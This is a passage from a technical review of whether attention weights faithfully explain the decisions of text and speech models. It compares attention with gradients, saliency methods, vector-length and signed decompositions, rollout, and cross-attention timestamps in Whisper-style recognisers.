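| Amazon | 5 | 4.3 | 10.3 | 7.6 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 5 | 7.0 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 87.7 |

When only one of the two removals flipped the decision, it was usually the removal of the top sentence. In just 1% to 3% of texts, removing the random sentence flipped the decision but removing the top one did not. The weights therefore give some information about which sentences affect the decision. But removing the top sentence left the decision unchanged at least 85% of the time, even for Amazon reviews, which average about four sentences.

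Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread over a text. A question about sport, for example, may contain several sentences that each reveal its topic. No ranking could then find a single decisive sentence, so attention should not be faulted for failing to find one. Their other result is harder to explain this way. They compared the full output probabilities before and after each removal, and removing the hidden state with the top weight often had almost the same effect as removing a random one, even when the top weight was 0.4 higher.

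### Removing states until the decision changes

When evidence is redundant, a test has to remove several states. Serrano and Smith removed states in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision flipped. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. Ideally they would have compared each ranking with the smallest set of states that flips the decision, but there are too many sets to search. A text of 16 sentences has 65,535 possible sets, and some of their models attend to hundreds of words.

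They compared the attention ranking with three others: a random ranking, a ranking by the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and a ranking by that gradient multiplied by the weight. The gradient estimates how much the probability would rise if a state received slightly more weight. If any of these orders flips the decision with fewer removals, the top states in the attention ranking were not the smallest set whose removal would flip it.

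Serrano and Smith trained 24 models, six for each dataset. Half were hierarchical, and half had a single attention step over all the words. Each half included models with a recurrent encoder that covered the full sequence, models with a convolutional encoder that mixed information only between close neighbours, and models with no encoder.

Removing hidden states in order of attention often changed the decision after fewer removals than removing them in random order. But in all 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In ten of them, it needed fewer on more than half of all texts. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often reduced the number slightly further. For some combinations of model and ranking, nearly every state had to be removed from at least half of the texts before the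 decision changed. Serrano and Smith point out that an explanation hundreds of words long would be of little use even if no shorter one existed.

This test favours gradients somewhat, because they measure support for the model's original decision, and the count of removed states ends when that decision flips. An attention weight doesn't indicate which class a state supports, and a state may have a high weight because it supports the runner-up. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that importance could also mean influence towards any class. But people who read a heat map as the reason for a prediction usually assume that the dark cells support it, and the test suits that reading.

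### How a ranking fails when single weights carry a signal

Attention can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose, for example, that a classifier answers "positive" when the weighted sum of four sentences' scores is above zero.

| Sentence | Attention weight | Score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 |

The sum is 1.7. No single removal flips the decision, but removing A changes the sum more than removing any other sentence, so the top weight correctly marks the most influential state. With A gone, 0.1 remains. The attention ranking removes B next, which raises the total because B opposed the decision, and the flip comes only when C goes too. Ranking by the scores removes A and then C, and the decision flips after two removals. (Dividing by the remaining weight changes the size of the sum but never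 its sign.)

Comparing the top state with a random one is also an easy test, since most random states have much lower weights. A ranking must also put the other states in the right order. Serrano and Smith's additional tests support this explanation. In 14 of the 24 models, removing the top state by gradient flipped fewer decisions than removing the top state by attention. Where gradients still did better overall, the advantage must have come from texts that required several removals. The difference also extended beyond states with tiny weights. In most models, the gradient-based rankings had typically removed at least 0.25 less of the original attention weight by the time the decision flipped than the attention ranking had.

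### Keeping the hidden states distinct

The number of removals needed to flip a decision depended heavily on the encoder. Models with convolutional encoders needed fewer than those with recurrent ones, and models with no encoder needed fewer still. Without an encoder, attention ranked the states about as well as gradients or better, although ranking by the product of the two often needed the fewest removals. Serrano and Smith concluded that recurrent encoders spread the evidence across many states. However, leaving out the encoder lowered these models' accuracy by 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points.

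Mohankumar and colleagues kept the encoder but made its states less alike. One version uses the training penalty on similar states, and a stricter one subtracts from each new state its component along the mean of the earlier ones. Either change should help, because when all the states are nearly equal, c − h_t in the removal formula is close to zero for every t, and removing a state has almost no effect, whatever its weight.

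They repeated Serrano and Smith's ranked removal on their own models. With ordinary encoders, they again had to remove a large share of the states to flip the decision on several datasets. With either modified encoder, removing states in order of attention flipped the decision much sooner.

Training with the penalty also changed the heat maps. On Yelp reviews, punctuation makes up 11.0% of the tokens, but it received 28.6% of the attention in the ordinary model and 3.1% in the model trained with the penalty. Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a separate program to pick a short set of words from which each model could still make its prediction. On IMDb, the share of attention on these words rose from 47% to 76% with the penalty, even though the sets became shorter. For anyone reading a heat map, these results are more useful evidence than the faster flips, because they concern words and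 not just hidden states.

Despite the gains elsewhere, accuracy on questions about CNN news articles fell from 63.1% to 58.2% with the penalty and to 54.3% with the stricter encoder. On SNLI, attention matched gradients slightly less closely than before.

Removing the encoder and penalising similar states are quite different changes, but both made decisions flip after fewer states were removed. This is good evidence that near-duplicate states cause the late flips. The results explain less about why gradients rank states better than attention does, because Mohankumar and colleagues compared the attention ranking only with a random one. Even when all the states are distinct, a state's weight doesn't show which class it supports. The retrained classifier is a new model, so its better heat map isn't evidence that the old model's map is accurate.

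### Choosing a saliency method instead

If gradients rank hidden states better than attention does, a developer could use gradients instead. Bastings and Filippova prefer saliency methods, such as gradients, for telling a developer which input words mattered, and they argue that most papers in the dispute have this goal and user in mind without saying so. For that purpose they see no reason to use attention, not even convenience, because a gradient takes one line of code. They also cite a 2019 study by Ding and colleagues in which saliency methods produced better word alignments than attention did, even in translation, where heat maps first became popular.

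They don't recommend a particular saliency method, though, and the choice matters. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared five of these methods with attention and with one another. Besides integrated gradients, it tested DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a blank input; LIME, which hides random sets of words and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs; and two approximations of SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the words. Grad-SHAP is based on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP is based on DeepLIFT.

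They tested a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's and DistilBERT, a small transformer. For DistilBERT they used attention rollout, which combines the attention maps from all layers into one score per word. The table gives the average rank correlation, Kendall's τ, on IMDb.

| Methods compared | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.25 |
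| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.11 |

The BiLSTM results fit Bastings and Filippova's argument well, since the saliency methods largely agree with one another and attention is the outlier. On DistilBERT, the saliency methods no longer agree. DeepLIFT agrees less with integrated gradients than with attention, and two approximations of the same quantity rank the words almost independently. Even on the BiLSTM, the saliency methods agree less on sentence pairs, with a τ of only 0.25 between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on SNLI.

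These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because unimportant words add noise to Kendall's τ. Neely and colleagues show a review sentence in which nearly every method highlights "technically", yet the average τ is 0.01. Disagreement among saliency methods also doesn't make attention more faithful. Bastings and Filippova are still right that these methods are designed to show what the developer wants to know. But a developer who replaces attention with saliency on a transformer still has to find out which saliency method to trust.

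Neely and colleagues suggest trying several methods and having people judge whether the explanations match their intuition. This would select for plausibility, but a developer needs faithfulness. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured both in three language models and found no detectable correlation between how well an explanation matched words marked by people and how well it did in a removal test.

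### Removing words from a language model's input

Most recent tests on decoder-only language models, which read from left to right, remove words from the input, and the model then recomputes every hidden state. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, set the input vectors of selected tokens to zero in Llama 3.1 8B. Their score, where higher is better, is the probability of the correct next token when only the top-ranked tokens remain, minus its probability when those tokens are removed, summarised over different numbers of tokens.

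| Ranking | Factual statements | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Mean attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Attention beats all three gradient methods here, the reverse of Serrano and Smith's result. But their gradient covered only the short step from the attention weights to the output, while these run back through the entire network and become unreliable on the way. Jantsch and colleagues' own method performs best. It traces the output back through each layer using the attention weights and the vectors they multiply. So following the whole path still seems to be the right aim, but an ordinary gradient does it poorly.

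Huang and Chan ran a test closer to the decision flips of 2019, deleting 5% of the tokens at a time and recording how often the answer changed. Attention from the last layer scored 0.276 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.302 on Mistral 7B, ahead of integrated gradients at 0.245 and 0.252. But integrated gradients did better than attention in both models on yes-or-no questions about a passage. The result also depends on whether the attention weights can change when a word is removed. Huang and Chan repeated their test that keeps each word with a set probability, this time with all attention weights frozen at their original values. Several methods then beat attention consistently, but by small margins, at finding words sufficient for the output.

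In all these tests, as in leave-one-out, the output may change because a text with missing words is strange rather than because an important word is gone. Serrano and Smith's design partly avoids this problem, since the encoder reads the intact text and only the average of its states changes.

Basu and Chakraborty tested how much the method of removing words affects the evaluation of explanations. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then counted how often the chosen tokens preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size. For attention in Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs from SNLI, this happened 86.4% of the time with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement, which is worse than chance. For Qwen 2.5, the two methods gave similar results, 77.3% and 77.5%. However, replacement,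 like deletion, can produce unnatural text, such as their example "gorgeous a seductive an".

The random sets were just as important, because removing almost any words damages the output. Across seven models and four English tasks, 18 of the 56 rankings tested by deletion did worse than random tokens. Of those 18, 14 were gradient rankings, which often favoured words like "a" at the start of a sentence.

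In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 60 errors made by small Qwen3 models and masked the top-ranked input tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction. When gradients ranked the tokens, this took 3.7 masked tokens on average. It took only 1.7 and 2.0 with two versions of relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. Serrano and Smith had warned that decision flips may be too coarse a measure for language models, since almost anything might change the next word. Tan and colleagues guard against this by using only errors where the model scored the wrong token clearly above the correct one. But they don't report how many tokens would have to be masked if they were chosen at random, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from damaging the prompt.

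One way to avoid testing a model on unfamiliar inputs is to include altered inputs in its training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats a removal test as valid only if the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way, a condition few existing models meet. A 2025 test called F-Fidelity fine-tunes the model on altered inputs. This changes the model, and Basu and Chakraborty object that an auditor needs to know about the one in use. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) instead asks researchers to state in advance which output they are explaining and which inputs they may alter, then to measure the effect on that output. This would prevent comparisons between scores that measure different things, though it wouldn't make the altered text more natural.

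## Weighing each token by the vector it contributes

Removing words from a prompt changes the computation the researcher wants to explain. Another approach leaves the computation unchanged and splits its result into one part per token. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) did this for the attention heads of a transformer.

A head adds up its weighted value vectors and multiplies the sum by its slice of the output matrix W_O. Multiplying each value vector first and adding afterwards gives the same result:

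W_O (α_1 v_1 + … + α_n v_n) = α_1 u_1 + … + α_n u_n, where u_t = W_O v_t

Token t therefore adds the vector α_t u_t to the head's output, and Kobayashi and colleagues score the token by that vector's length, α_t ‖u_t‖. Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their transformed vectors u_t have lengths of 0.1 and 5. The first token adds a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the second adds one of length 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is more than five times as long. A heat map of the weights would still make the first token look nine times as important as the second.

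For most tokens the correction is much smaller. On 992 Wikipedia passages, the vector lengths within a BERT head typically varied by about 22% around their average. Most of this variation comes from the matrices W_V and W_O, since the lengths of the hidden states entering a layer varied by only 12%. In the heads that Kobayashi and colleagues examined, the two matrices together stretched some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others.

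Brunner and colleagues' effective attention also uses the value vectors to correct the weights, but it normally leaves the weights unchanged for short inputs. Scoring each token by the length of the vector it contributes makes a difference for inputs of any size.

### Separator tokens in BERT

The inputs in this experiment were pairs of paragraphs, with a separator token after each paragraph. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found that BERT puts very high weights on the separators, although changing those weights hardly affected the words it predicted. They suggested that a head attends to a separator when the text contains nothing relevant to the head's function. The weights alone couldn't confirm this, because a high weight could also mean that the separator was contributing a lot to the head's output.

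The lengths support the suggestion, because the separators contributed little to the heads' outputs despite their high weights. The rank correlation between a separator's weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69, so separators with more weight tended to have shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the special token at the start of the input, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens, so the weights are most misleading for the tokens that stand out on a heat map.

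BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter transformed vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector's length was 0.75, with rarer words having longer vectors. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28.

A token with a short vector can still affect the output by taking weight away from other tokens. Suppose a separator has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of zero. Removing it and rescaling the other weights would make the head's output ten times as long. The separator keeps the head's output small, but its score is zero because the length measures only what a token adds to the output.

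### Lengths and word alignment

Kobayashi and colleagues also extracted word alignments from a German-to-English transformer, linking each English word to the German word with the longest weighted vector. When they read the alignments as each word was produced, the best layer's alignment error rate, averaged over five training runs, was 47.7% using the weights and 41.4% using the vector lengths. When they read them one step later, the rates were 29.8% and 25.0%. The 25.0% rate is lower than fast-align's 28.4% but higher than GIZA++'s 21.0%. The lengths did better than the weights mainly because the end-of-sentence token often had a high weight but a short vector.

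Vector lengths can also help to choose a layer. For the later reading, the layer with the longest weighted vectors had the best alignments, so a researcher could have found it without human annotations. The same rule fails for the earlier reading, where it picks a layer with an error rate of 83.0%.

### The residual connection and layer normalisation

A head's output is only part of the new hidden state. BERT also adds the old state through the residual connection, then normalises the result. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended the decomposition to these steps in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*.

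Normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and rescales each coordinate. Once the standard deviation of the total is known, all three operations apply separately to each token's part. The new state is therefore exactly a sum of one vector per token, plus a constant. This decomposition treats the standard deviation as fixed, so it leaves out each token's effect on that value.

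To compare context with preservation, Kobayashi and colleagues added up the vectors from all other tokens and took the length of the sum, M. They did the same for the vectors from the token's own previous state, which arrive through attention or the residual connection, to get a second length, called P here. The mixing ratio is M / (M + P). The table gives the average ratio, in percent, for BERT and for RoBERTa, a later model of the same design.

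| What the ratio takes into account | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Lengths of the attention vectors | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Weights, with an equal share for the residual connection | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Lengths, with the actual residual connection | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Lengths, residual connection and normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

BERT builds each token's new state mostly from that token's old state, though someone who looked only at the weights would conclude that it comes almost entirely from other tokens. This makes sense given BERT's training, in which the model predicts hidden words. Most words are visible, and for those the model mainly has to reproduce its input.

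The result seems to conflict with Brunner and colleagues, who attributed only 30.6% of a position's state after the first layer to the token at that position. But Kobayashi and colleagues sum the context vectors before taking a length, so vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Brunner and colleagues counted the response to each token separately and then added the responses, so nothing cancels. Their figure also includes the feed-forward network, which follows attention in every layer and which Kobayashi and colleagues left out.

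### Following attention back through the layers

A one-layer decomposition shows how the states entering that layer contribute, but those states already mix many tokens. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two methods for tracing attention back to the input. Both average the heads in each layer and combine the attention weights W with the residual connection in equal parts:

A = ½ W + ½ I

Here I is the identity matrix, in which every token has a weight of 1 on itself. In an example with two tokens and two identical layers, the first token has all its weight on itself, while the second has 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on itself. Adding the residual connection changes the second token's weights to 0.45 on the first and 0.55 on itself.

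Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path through the layers and adds the products. Information from the first token can reach the second position in the upper layer, with a weight of 0.45. It can also reach that position in the lower layer and stay there through the upper layer, with a weight of 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.25. The first token therefore gets 0.70 and the second 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30.

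Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow from each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the first token gets 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9 and the second 0.55. The computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, and *AtMan* (2023) found it impractical for large language models.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. For example, the verb after "the key to the cabinets" should be singular because "key" is singular. They replaced each token in turn with a placeholder and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. At the last layer, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

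But raw attention from the first layer reached 0.69, so a simple heat map from the right layer did about as well on this task. No method worked well on a DistilBERT model for film reviews, where Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients. The correlations at the last layer were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Part of the problem is that rollout assumes, at every layer, that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. The 2021 measurements show that in BERT, other tokens supply less than a fifth of the new state, not half. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) add in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* that rollout leaves out the value and output matrices, normalisation and the feed-forward networks.

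Biccari and colleagues also explain why rollout maps can lose detail. Multiplying many matrices of positive weights tends to make the rows of the product alike, although depth alone doesn't guarantee it. In the two-token example, after 12 layers the second token's score for its own position would be 0.55 to the power of 12, or less than 0.1%. Both positions would then have nearly the same scores, with almost all the weight on the first token. In transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, Biccari and colleagues found that the rows became more alike with depth. They therefore use rollout to describe how attention spreads, not to explain predictions.

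In language models that read from left to right, early tokens are available to every later position, so both methods favour them, as Abnar and Zuidema warned. *AtMan* adapted rollout to such a model and tested it on SQuAD, a set of questions about passages. Rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for *AtMan*'s own method, which changes attention weights and measures the effect on the output.

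Rollout also gives the same scores whichever answer the model ranks highest. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) acknowledges this but still uses rollout for image classifiers, because it stays close to the weights the transformer computed.

### Keeping the vectors separate

Rollout adds numbers where the network adds vectors. If a token's information arrives by two paths as opposite vectors, they cancel in the network, but rollout counts both paths. Later methods tried to keep more of the information in the vectors.

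Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) introduced ALTI in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. In each layer, ALTI splits the attention block's output, including the residual connection and normalisation, into one vector per token, and gives more credit to tokens whose vectors lie closer to the full output. It then combines these scores across layers. Ferrando and colleagues report that ALTI's explanations were more faithful than those from gradient methods. ALTI still reduces each vector to a number before moving to the next layer, so it can't detect when contributions along different paths cancel.

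*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) extends the measurement to the feed-forward network. Its method, Value Zeroing, sets one token's value vector to zero, keeps the attention weights the same, and measures how much the layer's output at another position changes.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, carried the vectors themselves through the whole network. They write the hidden state at position j as a sum of parts, h_j = h_j,1 + … + h_j,n, where part k comes from input token k. A head then passes on

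α_1 W_O W_V h_1,k + … + α_n W_O W_V h_n,k

as token k's part of the new state. Since every part is still a vector, opposite contributions can cancel along the way. At the end, the classifier's output layer converts each part into a contribution to the score of a class. These contributions can be positive or negative, and there is no need to measure lengths at all. DecompX did better than earlier gradient and vector methods in Modarressi and colleagues' faithfulness tests. It takes the attention weights as given, however, so it doesn't credit a token for changing where a head attends.

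### Tokens that push against the output

Direction matters within a single head too. Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (5, −1), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to an output of (4, 0). The second vector points in the opposite direction to the output, while the third is at right angles to it. Kobayashi and colleagues' method gives them the same score because both have a length of 1. ALTI doesn't distinguish them either, because both are at a distance of 5 from the output, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates.

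Attention weights have the same limitation, since softmax never produces a negative number. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a restaurant review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model classified the review as negative, but the attention weights and the length-based scores were positive for both phrases, so a reader could easily take "good service" as a reason for the negative classification.

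In their test, Liu and colleagues removed the token with the largest score, positive or negative. The model's confidence in its prediction should then fall if the score was positive and rise if it was negative. Anything else counts as a violation. They removed tokens in three ways and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of violations.

| Method | Other attention models | Transformers |
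|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Attention weight | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| Weight × vector length | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Attention rollout | – | 43.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5 | 41.9 |
| Weight × gradient | 6.9 | 28.7 |
| Weight × gradient, all layers | – | 21.2 |

Attention weights, vector lengths and rollout were barely better than random scores on transformers. Both transformers answered questions about images, so these results may not hold for text. The last two rows use the gradient with respect to the attention weight, as Serrano and Smith's rankings do, so its sign shows whether increasing the weight would raise or lower the model's output for the predicted class.

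Liu and colleagues name the ability to identify a sign as one of the main factors. Attention weights don't show whether a token supports or opposes the prediction, and another of their experiments suggests that they often pick the wrong token as well. On Yelp reviews, multiplying attention by the gradient reduced violations from 31% to 2%. Using only the gradient's sign, which keeps the same top token but can mark it as opposing the prediction, gave 16%. Using only its size gave 15%, even though all the scores were then positive, so the size must have helped by selecting a different token, one more likely to support the prediction. On AG News, size alone did better than sign alone, with 7% against 18%.

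### What the formulas show in a small model

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* derives the relation between weights and signed explanations exactly for a classifier with one attention layer. Take a single head, let θ be the weights of the output layer, and let f be the prediction, so that f = α_1 θ · v_1 + … + α_n θ · v_n. If x_t is the input vector of token t, then

∂f/∂x_t = α_t [ W_Vᵀ θ + (θ · v_t − f) / √d_k × W_Kᵀ q ]

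The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the token's value. The second is the effect of changing its key, which moves attention towards the token or away from it. The attention weight multiplies both, which helps explain why weights and gradients partly agree in shallow models. But the terms in the brackets can reverse the sign of the overall effect, and the weight doesn't show when this happens.

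The paper also gives an approximate formula for LIME, one of the saliency methods that Neely and colleagues compared. A word's LIME score is roughly proportional to α_t θ · v_t minus the same quantity for the placeholder that LIME uses to hide the word. If θ · v_t is zero, the first term is zero however large the attention weight α_t is. The paper presents this as an advantage of LIME, because the output layer has removed the token's contribution.

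That is right for the token's direct contribution, but the token still takes attention weight from the others, as a separator does in BERT. The exact gradient includes this effect, since its second term doesn't vanish when θ · v_t is zero. The approximation for LIME leaves the effect out because it assumes a long text in which no token holds a large share of the weight. Both formulas apply only to a single layer without a residual connection.

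### Signed contributions in language models

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, bring direction into the length-based approach. If o is the output of a head, token t's contribution weight is

α_t (u_t · o) / ‖o‖² = α_t × (‖u_t‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(u_t, o)

The cosine is 1 if the token's vector points the same way as the output, 0 if it is at right angles and −1 if it points the opposite way. In the three-token example, the contribution weights are 1.25, −0.25 and 0. They always sum to 1, as attention weights do, but a single weight can be above 1 or below 0. A second version uses the combined output of all the heads in a layer.

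Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested this second version on Llama 3.1 8B and three other language models of similar size. In every layer, they set the vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing the tokens with the highest contribution weights did more damage than removing those ranked highest by length or attention weight, and removing the lowest-ranked tokens did less. Adding direction improved the ranking more than adding length had. They excluded attention sinks because deleting them badly damages the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token gets 70.8% of the attention but only 14.2% of the contribution.

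They also measured how well each factor predicts the contribution weights of tokens after the first. Attention weight alone accounts for 45% of the variance, attention weight times length for 58%, and attention weight times cosine for 83%. These figures describe how the formula behaves in a real model but don't validate it, because the cosine is part of the contribution weight being predicted. The removal tests provide independent evidence that direction helps to find influential tokens, but they rank tokens by absolute value, so they don't test whether the signs are right.

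Even a correct sign shows only whether a token supports or opposes the output of one layer. A token that opposes this output may support the model's eventual answer if the output favours a different word. To show which tokens support or oppose the answer, a method has to start from the answer and work backwards.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) does this with a method called UNPACK. It splits the score of the predicted word among the heads and feed-forward networks that raised or lowered it, then passes each share back to whatever produced it, until all the credit reaches the input tokens. Each token ends up with a positive or negative total. Unlike DecompX, UNPACK also sends credit through the queries and keys, so a token can get credit for directing a head's attention elsewhere. Queries, keys and values each get a third of the credit. This split is a convention,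 but Chen and colleagues report that their results are stable when it changes.

The comparison of UNPACK with current methods includes AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation that also gives signed scores, and Information Flow Routes, which traces the size of contributions back through the layers. Information Flow Routes gives only positive scores, which don't depend on the predicted word. UNPACK passed the same perturbation test as these dedicated methods.

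Chen and colleagues then examined whether a large contribution implies a causal effect. They used GPT-2 small and prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Alice". Earlier researchers had intervened on heads to find which ones matter for this task. UNPACK ranked those heads near the top, but it also assigned large contributions to components in the first layer.

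To tell the two groups apart, Chen and colleagues ran control prompts without the task. With these prompts, the heads known to matter in the third to seventh layers appeared among the credited components 30 to 70 percentage points less often. The first layer's components received almost as much credit as before, so their contribution had little to do with choosing "Alice". Chen and colleagues compare them to a bias term, a constant that a model adds regardless of the input.

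*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) also separates contribution from causal effect. Following Kobayashi and colleagues, it measures an attention head's contribution by the length of its output, averaged over the tokens of a text, and then sets that output to zero to test whether the head matters. However, it takes the length before multiplying by W_O, so a head can score highly even if W_O shrinks most of its output before it reaches the rest of the model.

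## Cross-attention in speech recognition and attention changes in language models

Speech recognition works much like translation, with a recording in place of the source sentence. Each of the encoder's hidden states covers a few hundredths of a second of audio. The decoder's attention to these states is called cross-attention. Because the states follow the order of the recording, a heat map of the weights seems to show when the speaker said each word.

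### Reading word times off the weights

Captions, video indexes and audio search need a timestamp for each word, as *In-Sync* (2026) explains. Training rewards a recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper for writing the right words, not for timing each one, so developers often take the timestamps from its cross-attention. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) explains that if the frames with high weights were the important ones for a word, their position can serve as its timestamp.

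Whisper's encoder produces one state for every 20 ms of audio. If a word's attention weight falls on states 50 to 65, the word starts about 1.0 seconds into the recording and ends at about 1.3 seconds. Real attention maps are messier, so programs use dynamic time warping to look for the path that has the most weight and never moves backwards in the text or the recording.

The medium-sized Whisper has 384 cross-attention heads, and most of them don't follow the words. In *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025) counted a word as correct if its predicted end time was within 50 ms of the true one. On recordings of read English sentences, averaging all the heads gave an F1 score of 42.4, while averaging the ten with the most concentrated weights gave 80.7. Concentrated weights don't guarantee accuracy, though, since the single most concentrated head scored only 35.2.

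Yeh and colleagues made these maps by transcribing the audio with Whisper, then feeding the transcript back in letter by letter, which gives finer timing. The weights come from this second run, so although they can give a good alignment, they can't explain why the model chose those words. The same is true of the translation weights that researchers read one step late.

Language models that accept audio usually have no separate cross-attention. For live translation, *DOA* (2026) uses the self-attention weights between the generated text and the audio tokens instead. *LLM-ForcedAligner* (2026) trains a language model to predict timestamps directly, without using attention maps.

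### An encoder that reversed time

Timestamps from attention depend on each encoder state describing its own moment in the recording. In *The Conformer Encoder May Reverse the Time Dimension*, Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2024) trained a speech recogniser from 13 random starting points, using a Conformer encoder, which combines self-attention with convolution. In 12 of the runs, the encoder reversed the order of the recording, so the first words' cross-attention fell on the last encoder states.

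These models could still transcribe speech, though less accurately. On the harder development recordings, the best reversed model had a word error rate of 6.8%, compared with 5.8% for a model that kept the order. The reversal happened in the tenth of 12 blocks, where the self-attention output was much larger than the state arriving through the residual connection (average vector lengths of 60 and 23 in one example). Normalisation at the end of the block then removed most of what remained of the original order.

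The backward attention map correctly shows which encoder states the decoder used, but anyone reading times from it would place the first word at the end of the recording. Gradients with respect to the encoder's input still recovered the right order. Schmitt and colleagues never saw a reversal when they added a CTC loss, which trains the encoder's states to predict the text in order.

### Comparing cross-attention with saliency

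In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tested how well cross-attention shows which parts of a recording matter to the output. They used an English speech recogniser with 125 million parameters and two larger models, with 474 and 878 million parameters, that transcribe English and Italian and translate between them. They tested the models on about nine hours of speech from the European Parliament.

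Papi and colleagues made their saliency maps for the audio with a method called SPES. It starts with a spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy at each moment and frequency, and groups points with similar energy. In each of 20,000 rounds, it blanks out each group with probability 0.5, runs the model and measures how much the probabilities for each output token change. Points whose removal tended to change a token's probabilities get high scores for that token. For the encoder's output, they left the audio intact and set whole hidden states to zero, each with probability 0.7.

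Each attention weight covers all frequencies in 40 ms of audio. To match this, Papi and colleagues kept only the highest saliency score in each 40 ms window of the audio map. They then computed the Pearson correlation between attention and each saliency map, over all output tokens and time steps. The table gives results for attention averaged over all heads and layers. The large model's results on the other tasks were in the same range.

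| Task | Model | Correlation with audio saliency | Correlation with encoder-output saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English recognition | base | 0.577 | 0.752 |
| English recognition | small | 0.633 | 0.706 |
| English recognition | large | 0.621 | 0.718 |
| Italian recognition | small | 0.539 | 0.594 |
| English to Italian | small | 0.549 | 0.659 |
| Italian to English | small | 0.485 | 0.519 |

Papi and colleagues conclude that cross-attention captures about 50% of the relevance of the input and, at best, 52% to 75% of the relevance of the encoder's output. These percentages are correlations multiplied by 100, but the share of variance that two maps have in common is the square of their correlation. That share is 24% to 40% for the audio and 27% to 57% for the encoder's output, so calling cross-attention "half explanation" is generous by this measure.

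Attention matches the encoder-output map better in every row, as we would expect from context mixing. If an encoder state contains information from elsewhere in the recording, blanking out that audio can change the output even though the attention weight is on the state. Papi and colleagues use the gap to estimate the influence of context mixing at 6.6% to 16.7%.

That is too precise, because the two saliency maps also differ in other ways. Only the audio map had to be reduced from many frequencies to one score, and the correlation depends heavily on the method. On development data, averaging the scores in each window instead of taking the highest lowered the correlation from 0.572 to 0.459, a larger change than all but one of the gaps in the table. All the models were also trained with CTC losses, so the gap could be much wider for an encoder free to reorder the recording.

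The mismatch that remains at the encoder's output is more informative, because mixing inside the encoder can't explain it. The attention weights apply to the same states that Papi and colleagues set to zero. As in text models, the weights leave out the value vectors and everything the decoder does afterwards.

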